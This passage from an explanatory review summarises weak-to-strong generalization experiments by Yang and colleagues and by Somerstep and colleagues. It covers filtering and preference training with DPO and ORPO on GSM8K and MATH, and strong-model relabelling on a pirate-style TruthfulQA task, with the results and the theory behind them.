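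On MATH, the filter left too little data. Gemma-2b and Llama2-70b agreed on only 448 of the 6,000 questions, and the students trained on these scored between 11.0 and 13.2 percent. Yang and colleagues then added randomly chosen questions on which the models disagreed, to bring the set to 1,000. In this larger set, only 30.4 percent of Gemma-2b's solutions and 31.9 percent of Llama2-70b's were right. Since Gemma-2b solved 644 of the 6,000 questions in total, these figures imply that about 59 percent of the 448 agreed answers were right.

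The best first-stage students scored 14.0 percent on MATH with Llama2-7b as the teacher, 15.6 with Gemma-2b and 14.8 with Mistral-7b. One of the paper's tables reverses the last two scores, but its PGRs and second-stage results imply the order given here, so the table's labels are probably swapped. If so, the student that solved 14.8 percent of the problems with greedy decoding and 38.8 percent within ten attempts was also trained on Mistral-7b's solutions, and on 2,000 of them instead of 1,000. All three best students scored 2.6 to 3.0 points above prompted accuracy, a difference of less than 1.5 standard errors on 500 problems.

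### Using the weak model's mistakes

Yang and colleagues' second stage brings back the questions that the filter removed. It starts from the student trained on both kinds of text, although that student wasn't always the most accurate. With Gemma-2b as the teacher, it scored 56.03 percent on GSM8K, slightly below prompted accuracy, but it solved 85.14 percent of the problems at least once in ten attempts, compared with 80.14 percent for the student trained on its own text. The second stage needs varied solutions because it learns from the differences between them.

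For each question, the student writes ten solutions at temperature 1. If fewer than six share a final answer, the researchers drop the question. Otherwise they treat the most common answer as correct and build a pair:

- If the weak model gave a different answer, its solution becomes the rejected one, and the preferred one is a student solution with the common answer.
- If the weak model gave the common answer, its solution becomes the preferred one, and the rejected one is a student solution with some other answer.

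In the roommates problem, the student usually reaches 25, so the procedure labels its solution as preferred over the weak model's "10 + 5 = 15". A mistake that follows a learnable pattern is harmful in naive fine-tuning but useful here, because the student can learn to avoid it. The procedure backfires when the student is confidently wrong. If the student answers 15 in six of ten attempts and the weak model correctly answers 25, the procedure trains the student to reject the right solution.

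Yang and colleagues trained on these pairs with two methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred solution relative to the rejected one, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines a similar comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred solution. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

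| Dataset | Teacher | Before second stage | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2b | 56.03 | 64.52 | 63.91 |
| GSM8K | Llama2-7b | 62.62 | 66.19 | 68.16 |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7b | 68.39 | 70.96 | 72.18 |
| MATH | Gemma-2b | 14.20 | 11.60 | 16.00 |
| MATH | Llama2-7b | 14.00 | 12.00 | 15.00 |
| MATH | Mistral-7b | 14.80 | 13.40 | 17.00 |

The clearest success of the second stage is the gain of 8.49 points with Gemma-2b and DPO, which is about 4.5 standard errors. The final score of 64.52 percent is barely higher than the 64.06 percent that Llama2-70b reached from better demonstrations without any training. But Yang and colleagues note that choosing good demonstrations isn't easy in this setting, and the second stage depends less on a lucky choice.

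The weak model's solutions seem essential to this gain. With Llama2-7b as the weak model, Yang and colleagues also built pairs in which the strong model wrote both solutions. DPO on these pairs left accuracy at 62.40 percent, slightly below where it started, compared with 66.19 percent when each pair included a solution from the weak model. Pairs written entirely by the strong model mostly train it to favour answers it already favours.

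On MATH, DPO lowered accuracy and ORPO raised it with all three teachers. The ORPO gains amount to five, nine and 11 problems, so none is conclusive alone. ORPO also had the advantage of a search over three values of its main setting. Yang and colleagues cite other work that attributes DPO's declines in accuracy to its lack of regularization, meaning that its loss function does nothing to keep the probability of good solutions from falling. Wrong pairs could also contribute, since the student's most common answer is much less reliable on MATH.

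ORPO raised the GSM8K accuracy of Mistral-7b's student to 72.18 percent, which is three more problems than the strong ceiling model solved. Yang and colleagues also report that students trained with ORPO beat the ceiling model on the hardest MATH problems, at levels 4 and 5. Students can beat the ceiling model because it had only imitated one reference solution per question and had never trained on a rejected one.

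The newer Llama3 models gave a weaker result. On OlympicArena, the full method reached 15.65 percent, compared with 12.46 percent for naive fine-tuning, a difference of ten questions or 1.1 standard errors. In the first stage, the strong model did better when trained on the weak model's text (12.78 percent) than on its own (9.58 percent). Llama3-8b-instruct, which served as the weak model, was better at solving this test's problems than the strong model, so the advantage of using the strong model's own solutions depends on that model actually being stronger.

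### Relabelling by the strong model

Somerstep and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time, but without the filter. They put a few weak solutions in the strong model's prompt (three for GSM8K and two for MATH), had the model answer the other training questions, and then fine-tuned it on those answers. This improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's maths on both datasets. GPT-4o-mini gained little, presumably because it had less unused ability for the examples to bring out.

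The pirate task shows what relabelling protects. Somerstep and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini in three ways, and GPT-4o scored the content and style of its answers out of 10. The scores are averages over four weak teachers on a small version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions.

| Method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | 7.26 | 7.31 |
| Training in stages, through GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.77 | 7.31 |
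| One weak answer and one strong answer per question | 6.92 | 3.79 |

Training in stages, which had worked well for chess, taught the style but passed on the factual errors. The last method was a stand-in for the confidence loss, which the researchers couldn't use because OpenAI's service doesn't support custom losses. It kept most of the accuracy but lost much of the style, as expected when half of the training answers aren't written in pirate style. Of the three methods, only relabelling did well on both accuracy and style.

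The strong model can also correct the weak answers one at a time. Somerstep and colleagues tried this with biographies of famous women that contained deliberate errors. After training on the corrected versions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies scored 9.03 out of 10 for accuracy, slightly higher than before any training, and the model still wrote about women 96 percent of the time.

But a strong model that is shown a flawed answer may keep the flaw. One biography falsely credited the aerospace engineer Judith Love Cohen with an evacuation system that rescued a ship's crew in the Arctic. The strong model corrected her profession but kept the false rescue story. A plausible wrong step in a maths solution could survive correction in the same way, which is a reason to have the strong model solve the question from scratch.

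In their theory, the error from inferring the wrong behaviour shrinks with the number of demonstrations, $n$, at least as fast as $e^{-n\rho}$. For a biased teacher,

$$\rho = \frac{(\beta_{k^*}^\top \beta^w)^2}{36\sigma^2}$$

where $\beta_{k^*}^\top \beta^w$ measures how closely the teacher's behaviour matches the desired one, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the answers. A teacher that matches half as well needs four times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee. The proof also assumes that the strong model can already do the task, so relabelling can't supply a skill that the model lacks.

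### What relabelling leaves behind

A prompt holds only a few demonstrations, so the strong model may sometimes infer the wrong behaviour. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, show that the resulting error remains however many questions the strong model relabels. If $q(k' \mid x)$ is the probability that the trainer wants behaviour $k'$ for question $x$, and $P(k \mid x, k')$ is the probability that the strong model infers behaviour $k$ from demonstrations of $k'$, then the new labels show behaviour $k$ with probability

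$$\hat q(k \mid x) = \sum_{k'} q(k' \mid x)\,P(k \mid x, k')$$

Suppose the trainer always wants answers in a pirate's voice, but the strong model answers as a pirate only 90 percent of the time and as a standard assistant otherwise. One new label in ten is then in the wrong voice, whether there are 100 training questions or 100,000. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, in which the error shrinks as the prompt gets longer, because adding training questions doesn't lengthen the prompt.

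In the 2025 paper, Somerstep and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids this error in theory. It first separates the strong model's output into distinct behaviours and then uses the weak answers only to decide which of them the trainer wants. They tested a simple version on the pirate task, with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model:

1. Sample answers from the strong model in a mixture of voices.
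2. Sort the answers into clusters of similar text.
3. Find the cluster closest to the weak answers.
4. Fine-tune the strong model on that cluster alone.

The student learned the pirate style without losing accuracy, while relabelling kept the accuracy but didn't fully transfer the style. The procedure works here because pirate answers look different from ordinary ones. Correct and incorrect maths solutions can be almost identical, so clustering by similarity would probably fail to separate them. According to the paper, the procedure may not be practical for mathematical reasoning.

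The same paper returned to GSM8K with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Relabelling again beat naive fine-tuning but fell short of training on solutions written by GPT-4o. That gap overstates what a better use of the weak labels could recover, because GPT-4o is stronger than GPT-3.5-Turbo and the student may have learned things from its solutions that relabelling could not have drawn out of the student.
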